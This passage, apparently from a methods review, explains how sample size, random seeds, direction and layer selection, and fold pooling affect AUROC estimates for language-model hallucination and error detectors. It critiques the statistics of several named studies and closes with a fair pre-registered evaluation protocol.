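(1/12) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀ + 1/(n₁n₀)).

AUROC is the share of negatives that a positive outscores, averaged over all positives. If the scores carry no information, each positive's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. Averaging over n₁ positives divides that variance by n₁, which gives the first term. The same calculation for the negatives gives the second term, and the third is a correction that hardly matters beyond a few dozen cases.

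Unless the test set is very small, a useless detector's AUROC values across repeated test sets follow a bell curve around 0.5, and 95 percent of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95 percent range of a useless detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 | 0.079 | 0.34–0.66 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.39–0.61 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.42–0.58 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.026 | 0.45–0.55 |
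| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.47–0.53 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.042 | 0.42–0.58 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.092 | 0.32–0.68 |

Halving the width of the range takes four times as many cases.

The formula assumes that positives and negatives have the same score distribution. If half the positives score above every negative and the other half score below every negative, the true AUROC is still 0.5. But each positive then outscores either all or none of the negatives, so the variance of the share it outscores is 1/4 instead of 1/12. With 50 cases per class, the standard error rises from 0.058 to 0.071, and the range widens to 0.36–0.64. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) derives a variance for cases where the AUROC is 0.5 but the distributions differ.

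### Why the smaller class matters most

The last two rows of the table both describe tests with 1,000 cases. The test with 50 positives is no more precise than a balanced test with 200 cases, and the one with 10 positives is less precise than a balanced test with 54. Adding negatives shrinks only the 1/n₀ term, so with 50 positives, even unlimited negatives would leave a range of 0.42–0.58.

A real example comes from *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a study of wrong answers by four open models to medical questions. On one of its datasets, the automatically generated part of PubMedQA, Llama-3.1-8B made only 89 errors in 4,992 answers. A useless detector's range on all of those answers is 0.44–0.56, the same as on a balanced test with about 350 answers. For separate experiments on correcting the model's answers, the team held out a fifth of each dataset,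 which left about 18 of the 89 errors. They described comparisons with so few errors as underpowered.

New datasets often have this problem. Researchers usually choose the total sample size, but they can't choose how often the model will be wrong. Even a large sample may therefore contain few wrong answers (the positives) or few correct ones (the negatives).

### How many cases a weak signal needs

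The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a signal that is really there. Suppose a researcher counts a score as different from chance if it falls outside the 95 percent range. To have 80 percent power, the true AUROC must lie about 2.8 standard errors from 0.5: 1.96 to reach the edge of the range, and another 0.84 so that four scores in five fall beyond it. With n cases in each class, the standard error is close to √(1/(6n)), so the required number is

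n ≈ 2.8² / (6d²) = 1.31 / d²,

where d is the distance of the true AUROC from 0.5.

| True AUROC | Cases needed in each class |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | about 3,300 |
| 0.55 | about 520 |
| 0.60 | about 130 |
| 0.70 | about 30 |

This calculation uses the standard error for a useless detector, although the error changes a little as the true AUROC moves away from 0.5. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* has a formula for comparing two AUROCs that allows for this change. Adapted to compare one AUROC with a fixed 0.5, the formula gives 521 and 129 cases per class for true values of 0.55 and 0.60, so the simplification makes almost no difference here.

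The simple approximation is less accurate for very small samples. Mollan and colleagues simulated up to 100,000 datasets per setting and counted how often the statistical test found a difference. With six cases per group and a true AUROC of 0.9, the approximation predicts 67 percent power, but the simulated power was about 75 percent. With 15 cases per group and a true AUROC of 0.8, the approximation predicts 81 percent and the simulated power was 85 percent. With 50 or more cases per group, all the methods they compared gave similar answers.

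Detecting a true AUROC of 0.55 with 80 percent power takes about 1,050 questions if half of a model's answers are wrong, and about 5,500 if only 5 percent are. Many of the tests in this literature have a few hundred questions, which is enough to distinguish a moderately good detector from chance, but usually not one with a true AUROC of 0.55. With 50 cases per class, such a detector scores above the chance range only about 14 percent of the time.

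### Errors away from 0.5

The formula for guessing shows whether a score differs from chance. An interval around a score of, say, 0.62 or 0.85 needs a different formula, because the error shrinks as the AUROC approaches 1. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives the usual approximation for an AUROC of A:

variance = [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀),

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the probability that two randomly chosen positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ the probability that one positive outscores two negatives. These terms are necessary because pairs that share a case are not independent. At A = 0.5, both Q₁ and Q₂ equal 1/3, and the expression reduces exactly to the variance for guessing.

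*The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of a blood marker for acute lung failure, used this formula to check its sample size. With an expected AUROC of 0.75, about 41 positives and 152 negatives, the standard error is 0.047 and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.66 to 0.84. The study judged this interval narrow enough, but it is too wide to tell 0.75 from 0.70.

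The formula infers Q₁ and Q₂ from the AUROC alone, so it must assume a shape for the score distributions. This assumption usually does little harm. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the actual scores, on forty drug-discovery datasets. The two methods agreed closely and differed most on the two datasets that had only 8 and 16 positives. According to *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018), the formula also suits only scores without ties between the classes, and its intervals can be too narrow, partly because it underestimates the variance in small samples. Detectors that count disagreements among five sampled answers produce many ties because their scores can take only a few values.

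The common alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the test cases with replacement many times and recalculates the AUROC each time. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the results or is otherwise derived from them. The bootstrap assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions and can handle ties. With a few dozen or more cases in the smaller class, it is the safer choice for AUROCs away from 0.5.

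The bootstrap becomes unreliable with fewer cases. In *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, Tasche (2009) simulated credit scores with a true AUROC of 0.716, using 250 borrowers who repaid and between 5 and 50 who defaulted. With 15 defaulters or fewer, the bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often. With up to 20, they excluded 0.5 more often than an exact test did, so they were too narrow. Intervals based on a normal approximation did better below 20 defaulters, but they also covered the true value less than 95 percent of the time. Tasche ran only 100 simulations per size, so these cut-offs are rough.

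The bootstrap fails partly because five cases can form only 126 different resamples, so a thousand rounds mostly repeat the same ones. An exact test of whether a score differs from chance avoids this problem. The exact Mann-Whitney test covers every way the positive and negative labels could be assigned to the ranked cases, and a permutation test approximates this by shuffling the labels many times. Shuffling also handles ties correctly.

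### The RAGTruth column of PARALLAX

Most of the detectors in *PARALLAX* scored near chance on RAGTruth. Whether the test could have detected a useful signal depends on how many answers Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored. Their RAGTruth sample has 153 hallucinated answers and 347 faithful ones, and they describe a strict split of each corpus into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing.

| | Test split only | All 500 answers |
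|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated / faithful answers | 31 / 69 | 153 / 347 |
| Standard error under guessing | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 95 percent range of a useless detector | 0.38–0.62 | 0.445–0.555 |
| Published scores outside the range | 0.78 | 0.39, 0.57, 0.57, 0.78 |
| Power for a true AUROC of 0.55 | 12 percent | 43 percent |
| Power for a true AUROC of 0.60 | 36 percent | 95 percent |

If the near-chance results on RAGTruth come from the test split alone, they are weak evidence, because a detector with a true AUROC of 0.60 would have scored within the chance range almost two times in three. If they come from all 500 answers, they rule out a true AUROC of 0.60 for most of the methods, but not one of 0.55.

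The paper gives no confidence intervals for RAGTruth, but its intervals for other corpora suggest the larger number of test answers. For the trained probe DRIFT on HaluBench (AUROC 0.915), the published interval is 0.049 wide. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a width of 0.052 for all 500 HaluBench answers and 0.116 for a fifth of them. For SAPLMA on TruthfulQA (AUROC 0.751), the published width is 0.046, and the formula gives 0.047 for all 1,634 answers and 0.105 for a fifth. Five-fold cross-validation may explain how every answer could be tested. With 500 answers, each round would train a probe on 400 and score the other 100, so every answer would be scored by a probe that was not trained on it. This would also match the paper's statement that the full training size on RAGTruth was 400.

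With all 500 answers, four of the 21 scores in the column fall outside the range for a useless detector, although the paper reports that no method significantly exceeded chance. The permutation tests may explain the difference. The paper reports only 30 label shuffles for each of its high scores, and a test with 30 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/31, or about 0.03. If the RAGTruth tests also used 30, no score, including the 0.78, could have reached significance after a correction for 21 methods.

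### Twenty-one detectors on one test set

A useless detector's score falls outside its 95 percent range one time in twenty, so 21 useless detectors produce about one such score on average. If their scores were independent, the chance of at least one would be 66 percent. A simple correction divides the permitted error rate of 5 percent by the number of detectors, which widens the range from 1.96 to about 3.04 standard errors on either side of 0.5. On all 500 RAGTruth answers, the corrected range is 0.41–0.59. The two scores of 0.57 fall inside it, while 0.78 and PRISM's 0.39 remain outside, so PRISM would be inverted on this corpus rather than useless.

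The detectors' results are correlated because they score the same answers and many use the same hidden states. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* therefore includes a covariance term when it compares two AUROCs measured on the same cases. The correlation does not change the expected number of false alarms, but it concentrates them in fewer test sets, so most test sets produce none and a few produce several. The correction above remains valid under any correlation, although it is stricter than necessary when the detectors are very similar.

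Correlation between scores also weakens the argument that so many near-chance scores must mean the signal is missing. The average of 20 independent scores has less than a quarter of the standard error of a single score, but if every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the average still has 72 percent of a single score's error. On RAGTruth, DRIFT and its simplified version both scored 0.47 and SAPLMA scored 0.46. All three are linear probes on the upper layers of one model, so together they provide little more evidence than one result, because an unlucky sample of hallucinated answers would have lowered all three scores.

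### Five correct answers

The most extreme recent case comes from an audit of small models that can run on a phone or laptop. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on compressed versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions without access to any documents. Llama answered 12 correctly and Qwen answered 5, so the right answers were the smaller class. These are the AUROCs with their bootstrap intervals:

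| Detector | Llama, 12 correct | Qwen, 5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin (the model's own confidence) | 0.72 (0.57–0.84) | 0.89 (0.82–0.95) |
| Word overlap between sampled answers | 0.84 (0.75–0.91) | 0.87 (0.77–0.97) |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meanings among samples) | 0.69 (0.50–0.86) | 0.89 (0.80–0.96) |
| Contradictions between samples | 0.72 (0.54–0.88) | 0.86 (0.72–0.96) |

The intervals are between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, and some are probably too narrow. The Qwen column is based on five correct answers, which can be resampled in only 126 distinct ways. For Qwen's token margin, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a width of about 0.19, while the published width is 0.13. Each correct answer accounts for a fifth of the AUROC, so one lucky guess that the detector misjudged could lower the score by up to 0.2.

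Mittal and Mittal emphasize that the order of the detectors "actively inverts" between the models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. The data can't support this, because all four Qwen scores lie within 0.04 of each other, and four detectors in random order would give a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. Mittal and Mittal are more careful in their limitations section, where they attribute the overlapping intervals to the small number of correct answers and advise against reading a clean ranking into either column.

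The same audit contains a near-chance result on a better-balanced test. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, the eight AUROCs ran from 0.46 to 0.59. An automatic grader marked about 60 percent of the answers correct, so a useless detector would typically score between 0.42 and 0.58. Only the 0.59 fell outside that range, and one such score among eight is unremarkable. Mittal and Mittal blame the grader, because they would expect models of this size to get less than 30 percent right. They estimate that it marked about half of the wrong answers correct.

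Random grading errors at that rate would explain only part of the drop. If 30 percent of the answers were correct and the grader also marked half of the wrong ones correct, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would still have a measured AUROC of about 0.64. The intervals for token margin on Llama (0.40–0.56) and semantic entropy on both models (up to 0.59) are entirely below that value. So either the grader's errors were worse or not random, or these detectors work less well on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA. Two hundred reasonably balanced cases were enough to rule out a strong signal, though there could still be a weak one.

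### Answers that share a prompt

All these formulas assume the test cases are independent. Researchers often collect several answers to each prompt, and answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other in score and label, so the number of answers overstates the amount of evidence.

Suppose a test has 50 prompts with ten sampled answers each, and the model gets all ten right on half of the prompts and all ten wrong on the other half. The formula gives a useless detector a range of 0.45–0.55 for 250 positives and 250 negatives. But if the detector gives nearly the same score to all ten answers to a prompt, the test effectively has 25 cases per class, and the range is 0.34–0.66. A score of 0.60 would then look like a clear signal if all 500 answers were counted separately, even though it is within the range for a useless detector.

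Most cases lie between these extremes. When all m answers to a prompt have the same label, the variance increases by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the ranks of two answers to the same prompt. With ten answers and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5 and the standard error is 2.3 times as large, which gives a range of 0.38–0.62 for the same 500 answers.

Shared prompts can also make a test more precise than the formula suggests. The TruthfulQA data in *PARALLAX* pair a true answer with a false one for each of 817 questions, giving 1,634 answers. If a question raises the scores of both its answers, its false answer outscores more of the true answers, but its true answer is outscored by fewer of the false ones. These effects tend to cancel, so treating the 1,634 answers as independent overstates the error. When all the answers to a prompt share a label,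 treating them as independent understates it.

The usual remedy is to resample prompts instead of answers, keeping all the answers to a prompt together. The reliability of the bootstrap then depends on the number of prompts, so a test set of twenty prompts with fifty answers each provides only twenty units to resample. Similarly, if all the answers to a prompt share a label, a permutation test must move that label as a block.

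The right unit to count also depends on the claim. The role-play data of von Klinski and colleagues include 8,916 responses but only fifteen roles. They are good evidence about new questions put to one of those roles, such as the flat-earther or the medieval physician, but much weaker evidence about a new role.

### Near-chance scores on large test sets

Small samples cannot explain every near-chance score. Vankadaru and colleagues fitted linear probes on each of their four medical datasets and tested them on the others. The largest dataset, MedQA, has more than 10,000 questions from medical licensing exams. The table shows the scores on MedQA, along with the range where a useless detector would score 95 percent of the time, calculated from each model's numbers of right and wrong answers.

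| Model | Chance range on MedQA | Fitted on MedMCQA | Fitted on PubMedQA, generated | Fitted on PubMedQA, expert-labelled | Fitted on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.489–0.511 | 0.614 | 0.474 | 0.494 | 0.661 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.487–0.513 | 0.511 | 0.508 | 0.491 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.487–0.513 | 0.492 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.488–0.512 | 0.762 | 0.593 | 0.543 | 0.785 |

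Seven of the twelve transfer scores lie inside the chance range, including all six for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA. These six probes are very unlikely to have a true AUROC above 0.53 on MedQA. The ranges assume that the team scored the whole dataset, which the paper implies but does not state. If the team scored only a fifth of it, the ranges would be about 0.47–0.53, still far narrower than the range for a test with 100 answers.

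The lack of transfer is therefore established for these probes and needs one of the other explanations. The two models do carry a weak signal on MedQA, since probes fitted there scored 0.58 and 0.59, about twelve standard errors above chance. On a test with 50 cases per class, those scores would also have fallen inside the chance range, and a reader could not have told them from the transfer scores.

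Large test sets also make very small effects statistically significant. The BioMistral probe's AUROC of 0.474 on MedQA is more than four standard errors below 0.5, so its inverted ranking is unlikely to be due to chance. Reversing that ranking would still order only about 53 of every 100 pairs correctly.

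## Random seeds and choices made after seeing the scores

A large test set reduces the error that comes from having few cases, but researchers who retrain a detector or sample new answers still often get a different AUROC on the same questions. Rerunning can raise or lower the score. Researchers also have to choose a layer, a direction and a way of combining results, and some choose after seeing the scores. This tends to raise the AUROC, and near 0.5 the increase can look like a weak signal.

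### What a seed changes

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Runs with different seeds can differ in several ways, and a paper that reports "five seeds" may have varied any of them.

| What the seed controls | What differs between runs |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights, and therefore its activations, its answers and its mistakes |
| Probe training | The probe's starting weights and the order of its training examples |
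| Sampled answers | Any score based on disagreement, and often which answers count as wrong |
| Data splits | Which examples fit the detector and which test it |

The second row hardly matters for a penalized logistic regression, which reaches the same solution from any starting point, so a new seed changes the probe only by changing the data it is fitted to. A rerun that applies a frozen probe to new samples measures less of the variation than a rerun that refits the probe.

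To measure the effect of sampling, Darshan and colleagues drew 18 answers from LLaDA for each of 50 prompts per dataset and estimated how often the answers to a prompt agreed. Estimates from three answers differed from the 18-answer value by only about 0.009 when averaged over many draws, but a single draw was off by about 0.14. Using all 18 answers also moved about a fifth of the hallucinated prompts between Ghost errors (the same wrong answer repeated) and Flickering ones.

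*TRACE* (2026) trains detectors of unsafe responses with three seeds. The seeds change the detector's data split and training, but all three runs use the same previously trained representation, and the paper warns that the spread omits variation in that representation. AUROC can be stable across seeds even when the false positive rate at a fixed threshold is not. On the S-Eval dataset, for answers by Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.984 with a standard deviation of 0.001, while the false positive rate was 0.061 with a standard deviation of 0.028.

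### Why scores vary more on unfamiliar data

Training determines a network's behavior only on data like the training data, so two runs can behave alike on such data but differently on other data.

Suppose a probe's score is x₁ + b·x₂. In the training data, positives exceed negatives by two standard deviations on x₁, and x₂ is 0 in every example. Because b affects no training score, gradient descent without a penalty on large weights leaves b at its random starting value. The in-distribution AUROC is 0.92 for any b. On new data, suppose positives exceed negatives by one standard deviation on x₁ and by two on x₂, with both features independent and normally distributed. The AUROC on the new data is then 0.90 for a run that started with b = 0.5 and 0.50 for a run that started with b = −0.5.

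*Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023) reported this pattern in image classifiers before most of the language-model work. The researchers retrained the same networks with different seeds and tested seven detectors each time. The table shows results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with pictures of house numbers as the out-of-distribution data. Detector scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. Chance is 0.5 here because half the test images are out-of-distribution.

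| | Mean | Standard deviation over seeds | Gap between best and worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy on familiar images | 0.927 | 0.003 | not reported |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Energy score | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Resampling the unfamiliar images for one trained ResNet gave AUROCs with standard deviations below 0.003 and never changed the detectors' order, so the large spread came from training. The spread was also uneven, and when the unfamiliar images came from the more similar CIFAR-100, the three detectors that use the classifier's outputs took the top three places in the same order on every seed.

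Szyc and colleagues repeated the experiment with a text classifier built on BERT, an early language model. The classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.001 across seeds, but five of the seven detectors ranked first in detection accuracy on at least one seed and last or next to last on another.

Evidence from newer language models is more limited and more mixed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested probes that predict whether an answer is correct, using three seeds to vary the data splits and the sampled answers. The standard deviation of the probes' scores was below 0.02 for ten of eleven models. It was about 0.20 for transfer between datasets with Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, compared with less than 0.01 for transfer within a domain. With a standard deviation of 0.20, one run at 0.5 is compatible with a typical score of 0.3 or 0.7. The 0.20 is itself a very rough estimate, because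 three values are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) reports a milder case. Its detector uses only the part of an answer's representation that the question does not account for. Over five seeds with two Qwen3 models, the standard deviation of the detector's scores was typically below 0.004 on familiar datasets and only slightly higher on unfamiliar biomedical questions. SAPLMA, the older hidden-state classifier, varied notably more on those questions with one of the models. Unfamiliar data do not make every detector unstable, so each detector has to be rerun to find out whether it is stable.

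### Seed spread and test-set error

Averaging over seeds reduces one error and leaves the other alone. Take a test with 50 positives and 50 negatives, where the standard error under guessing is 0.058. Suppose that retraining the detector changes its score with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that a team averages five seeds on the same test cases. If the two errors are independent, the total error of the average is

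√(0.058² + 0.03²/5) = 0.060.

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 across five seeds, the usual standard error over seeds is 0.03/√5 = 0.013. This gives an average score of 0.55 a 95 percent interval of 0.52–0.58, which excludes chance. The correct interval, which also accounts for the limited number of test cases, is 0.43–0.67. Running a hundred seeds would not help, because every run uses the same test cases and the total standard error can't fall below 0.058. Using ten times as many test cases would reduce it to 0.023 with the same five seeds.

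Both errors appear in *BEACON* (2026), a hallucination detector that combines several uncertainty signals. On one seed its AUROC was 0.794, with a bootstrap interval of 0.763–0.825, or a standard error of about 0.016. The paper's main result is the mean over five seeds, 0.8123 ± 0.0102. (The 0.0102 is a standard deviation calculated by dividing by five; the usual sample estimate divides by four and gives 0.0114.) The paper attributes the variation to the train/test split, so these seeds probably do change the test cases. But every split comes from the same 7,617 examples, so the spread doesn't include the error from having collected those examples rather than others.

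Papers also mix up standard error and standard deviation. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) trained each classifier 20 times on different splits and described "standard errors" of about 0.02 as very small. The standard deviation between runs is about 0.09 (0.02 × √20) if 0.02 is the standard error of the mean over 20 runs, but only 0.02 if the paper used the wrong term.

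### What a spread of 0.001 leaves out

In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) report one of the smallest published spreads. They built a detector for questions outside the specialties of two medical models, EYE-LLaMA for eye medicine and MentaLLaMA for mental health. For each question, they switched off a layer's most active neurons, five at a time up to 30, until another language model judged that the answer had changed. They treated an early change as a sign that the question was unfamiliar. To get a p-value for each layer, they compared the question's score with those of familiar calibration questions, a method called conformal detection. They then combined the p-values from three layers.

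One study reports that the standard deviation of its AUROC over five runs is "typically as low as 0.001". Each run randomly split the familiar questions into 20 percent for calibration and 80 percent for testing, so any two runs shared about four fifths of their familiar test questions. The unfamiliar questions, the model and the layers stayed the same. For EYE-LLaMA, the detector's AUROC was 0.83 on COVID-QA, a set of 2,019 unfamiliar questions. If the team used all of them, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error from test-set sampling of nearly 0.006 even with unlimited familiar questions, more than five times the reported standard deviation.

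Design choices moved the score much further. These are the AUROCs for EYE-LLaMA on COVID-QA:

| Version of the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw score from layer 7, 15 or 22 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.48 |
| P-value from layer 7, 15 or 22 | 0.77, 0.61, 0.56 |
| Three layers, Bonferroni method | 0.67 |
| Three layers, harmonic mean | 0.76 |
| Three layers, geometric mean | 0.80 |
| Three layers, arithmetic mean | 0.83 |

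Gupta and colleagues chose the three layers because earlier work assigns them to different stages of processing, a reason that does not depend on the scores. They give no such reason for using the arithmetic mean, which scored highest.

The first two rows of results are harder to explain. Converting a score to a p-value reverses its direction but otherwise keeps the questions in the same order, so the conversion alone should not change how well a layer separates them. Yet it apparently raised layer 7 from near chance to 0.77. Something else must differ between the two versions, perhaps the treatment of questions whose answers never changed. A reader who saw only the 0.001 would think the result was more certain than it is.

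### Choosing the direction afterwards

Researchers may not know in advance whether a high score should mean a right answer or a wrong one. Some therefore compute the AUROC, A, and report the larger of A and 1 − A, which is never below 0.5. For a useless detector, A differs from 0.5 by 0.8 standard errors on average. With 50 cases per class, the standard error is 0.058, so the reported score averages 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.058, or about 0.55.

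The rule also hides differences among weak detectors. On the same test, true AUROCs of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 all give an average reported score of about 0.55. The average reported score for a detector with a true AUROC of 0.60 is barely inflated, because its measured AUROC rarely falls below 0.5 by chance. The distortion is therefore largest when a study is testing whether there is any signal at all.

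*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detection methods on 17 datasets and four open models. Every detector works on the same generated answers, and its scores are supposed to rise with the risk of hallucination. But none of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main results is below 0.50. The lowest is 0.5006, and more than 30 lie between 0.50 and 0.52. If the team had fixed the direction of every score beforehand, some near-chance AUROCs should have fallen just below 0.5.

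The most likely explanation is that the benchmark uses the labels of the full test set to choose each detector's direction. If it used separate validation data, a useless detector would still score below 0.5 about half the time. Using the test labels this way could raise scores substantially on the smaller datasets. HumanEval, one of the two coding datasets, has 164 problems, so a 20 percent test split contains at most 33. A useless detector would average about 0.58 on a split of that size if its direction were chosen from the test labels. This method would also hide inverted detectors, because an AUROC of 0.30 would become 0.70.

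Alvi and colleagues did not reverse their confidence scores, whose AUROCs were near chance and as low as 0.41. Reversing the scores would have given AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.59, which a reader might take for a weak signal.

### Choosing the best layer or score

A researcher who trains one probe on each layer of a 32-layer model has 32 test scores to choose from. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If all the probes are useless and each class has 50 cases, each score has a standard error of 0.058, so the best score averages 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058, or 0.62. Neighboring layers carry similar information, so the actual increase over 0.5 is smaller. If the scores of every pair of layers have a correlation of ρ, the increase is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

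| Average reported score of useless detectors | 50 per class | 250 per class | 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, direction fixed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One layer, better direction | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Best of 32 layers, correlation 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Best of 32 layers, correlation 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Best of 32 independent layers | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Best of 32 independent layers, better direction for each | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

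Cross-validation does not remove this rise if the same held-out scores are used both to choose the layer and to report the result. *The Confidence Manifold* selects layers by their average score on held-out folds and describes this as preventing leakage. This does prevent the probe from being evaluated on its own training examples, but if the published score is the selected layer's average on those same folds, it is still partly due to luck. With at least 640 balanced samples per dataset, the rise would be below 0.05 even for 32 independent layers, and probably far smaller for real layers.

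A published case shows how much selection can raise an AUROC near chance. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) compares its own classifier with four scores based on disagreement between sampled answers. For Llama 4 Maverick on SciQ, a set of science questions, the four scores averaged 0.476, 0.476, 0.535 and 0.550 over five seeds. The main comparison reports 0.580 for the group, which is higher than any of these averages. Averaging the best score from each run would produce this excess. The mean of all four scores is 0.51, so selection seems to have added 0.07.

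This selection helped the competing methods, but the classifier still scored higher, at 0.857. The same results show that scores can vary across seeds even without training. The four scores involve no fitting, yet their standard deviations ranged from 0.023 to 0.075, so the seeds must have changed the test questions or the sampled answers.

Unequal tuning can also push a competing method's AUROC toward 0.5. Mbacke and colleagues compared their method with APRICOT, an earlier classifier that uses embeddings of the question and answer. APRICOT scored between 0.41 and 0.54 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, with nine scores below 0.5. They ran it with its default settings and acknowledge that tuning it for each task would probably improve it. They describe their own method as needing no tuning, but it searches for the settings with the highest cross-validated AUROC. APRICOT's near-chance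 scores are therefore weak evidence about how well this kind of classifier can perform.

### Averaging folds or pooling them

After five-fold cross-validation, a researcher can compute an AUROC on each held-out fifth of the cases (a fold) and average the five, or pool all the scores and compute one AUROC. The averaged AUROC compares only cases in the same fold, while the pooled AUROC also compares cases from different folds.

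Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, used both averaging and pooling to compare thirteen detectors on seven datasets. The winning type of detector changed on one dataset, which has 30 sets of questions about long financial and regulatory documents. One of the two winners, Gated Hybrid, measures disagreement in meaning when the sampled answers differ and uses a trained classifier when they all agree. The other, CoCoA SP, needs no training and multiplies the uncertainty of an answer by its distance in meaning from the other samples. With answers by GPT-4.1-mini, Gated Hybrid came first under averaging, with 0.731 against 0.683 for CoCoA SP, but CoCoA SP came first under pooling, with 0.728 against 0.688.

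The published pooled scores are consistent with 14 cases in one class and 16 in the other, which gives 224 pairs, while five folds of six cases contain only about 44. Reversing one pair in a fold with three positives and three negatives changes the average across folds by 0.022, so Gated Hybrid's lead of 0.048 amounts to about two pairs. The bootstrap intervals for the pooled scores overlap almost completely (0.53–0.92 for CoCoA SP and 0.47–0.88 for Gated Hybrid), and the results don't show that either method is meaningfully better.

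On a larger dataset, the two calculations differ for another reason. These are the scores on 200 SQuAD questions answered by GPT-5.4:

| Detector | Trained? | Average of folds | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK (token entropy and variation in confidence) | No | 0.745 | 0.736 |
| CoCoA SP | No | 0.621 | 0.623 |
| Gated Hybrid | Partly | 0.655 | 0.605 |
| Stacked Hybrid | Yes | 0.678 | 0.588 |
| Stacked Spectral | Yes | 0.660 | 0.573 |

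Pooling hardly affected the untrained scores but lowered the fully trained ones by about 0.09. Each fold has its own classifier, so a score of 0.4 from one may not mean the same as a 0.4 from another, but pooling compares them as if they were on the same scale.

In an extreme case, pooling makes a useless classifier look perfectly inverted. Suppose a test has 15 positives and 15 negatives, each case forms its own fold, and the classifier always predicts the share of positives in its training data. A held-out positive scores 0.48, because 14 of the other 29 cases are positive, while a held-out negative scores 0.52, because 15 of them are. Every positive therefore scores below every negative, and the pooled AUROC is 0. Pawar and colleagues kept the class shares similar across folds, which limits this effect but does not put the classifiers' scores on one scale.

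Computing AUROC within each fold and averaging the results is better for trained detectors, because in real use a single classifier scores every case. For a score that involves no fitting, pooling the folds adds pairs and has no drawback.

### What a fair protocol fixes in advance

A team can make most of these choices before it computes any score on the out-of-distribution labels:

- The direction comes from the meaning of the score or from labelled in-distribution data. A detector that then scores 0.30 counts as inverted.
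- The layer, the settings and the rule for combining layers come from validation data that play no part in the final test.
- Competing detectors get the same search over settings as the new one.
- The plan names the random steps that will vary, the number of seeds and the summary to report, such as the mean over all runs.
- The plan also settles how to combine folds and which answers to exclude, for instance refusals.

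A layer fixed in advance can still be a poor choice. Kumar's deception probes at layer 27 missed a signal that was readable at layer 34. Searching across layers is reasonable as long as the search and the final score use separate data.

A team that has already searched on the test set can still estimate the best score it would have found by chance. It shuffles the labels, repeats the whole search over every layer and both directions, and records the highest AUROC. Several thousand shuffles give the distribution of best scores for detectors with no real signal. With 50 cases per class, that distribution could center anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.64, depending on how similar the layers are, and a published 0.60 has to be compared with it instead of with 0.5.

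## Tests that separate the explanations

Suppose a team fits a linear probe to flag a model's wrong answers. The probe has an AUROC of 0.85 on held-out questions from its training dataset, but only 0.53 on a new dataset with 250 wrong and 250 right answers. A missing signal, a wrong feature, the design of the benchmark or a noisy score could each explain this result. These explanations make different predictions, and the team can check most of them with some extra labels and a few refits.

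### Does the interval exclude 0.5, and does it exclude useful values?

A confidence interval can include 0.5 and still rule out every AUROC high enough to be useful. If a team decides beforehand that it would not use a detector with an AUROC below 0.60, what it can conclude from a score of 0.53 depends on the size of the test set. The intervals below use Hanley and McNeil's formula.

| Cases in each class | 95 percent interval | Conclusion |
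|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42–0.64 | The probe could be useless or useful |
| 250 | 0.48–0.58 | The probe is not useful, but may have a weak signal |
| 5,000 | 0.52–0.54 | The probe has a real signal that is too weak to use |

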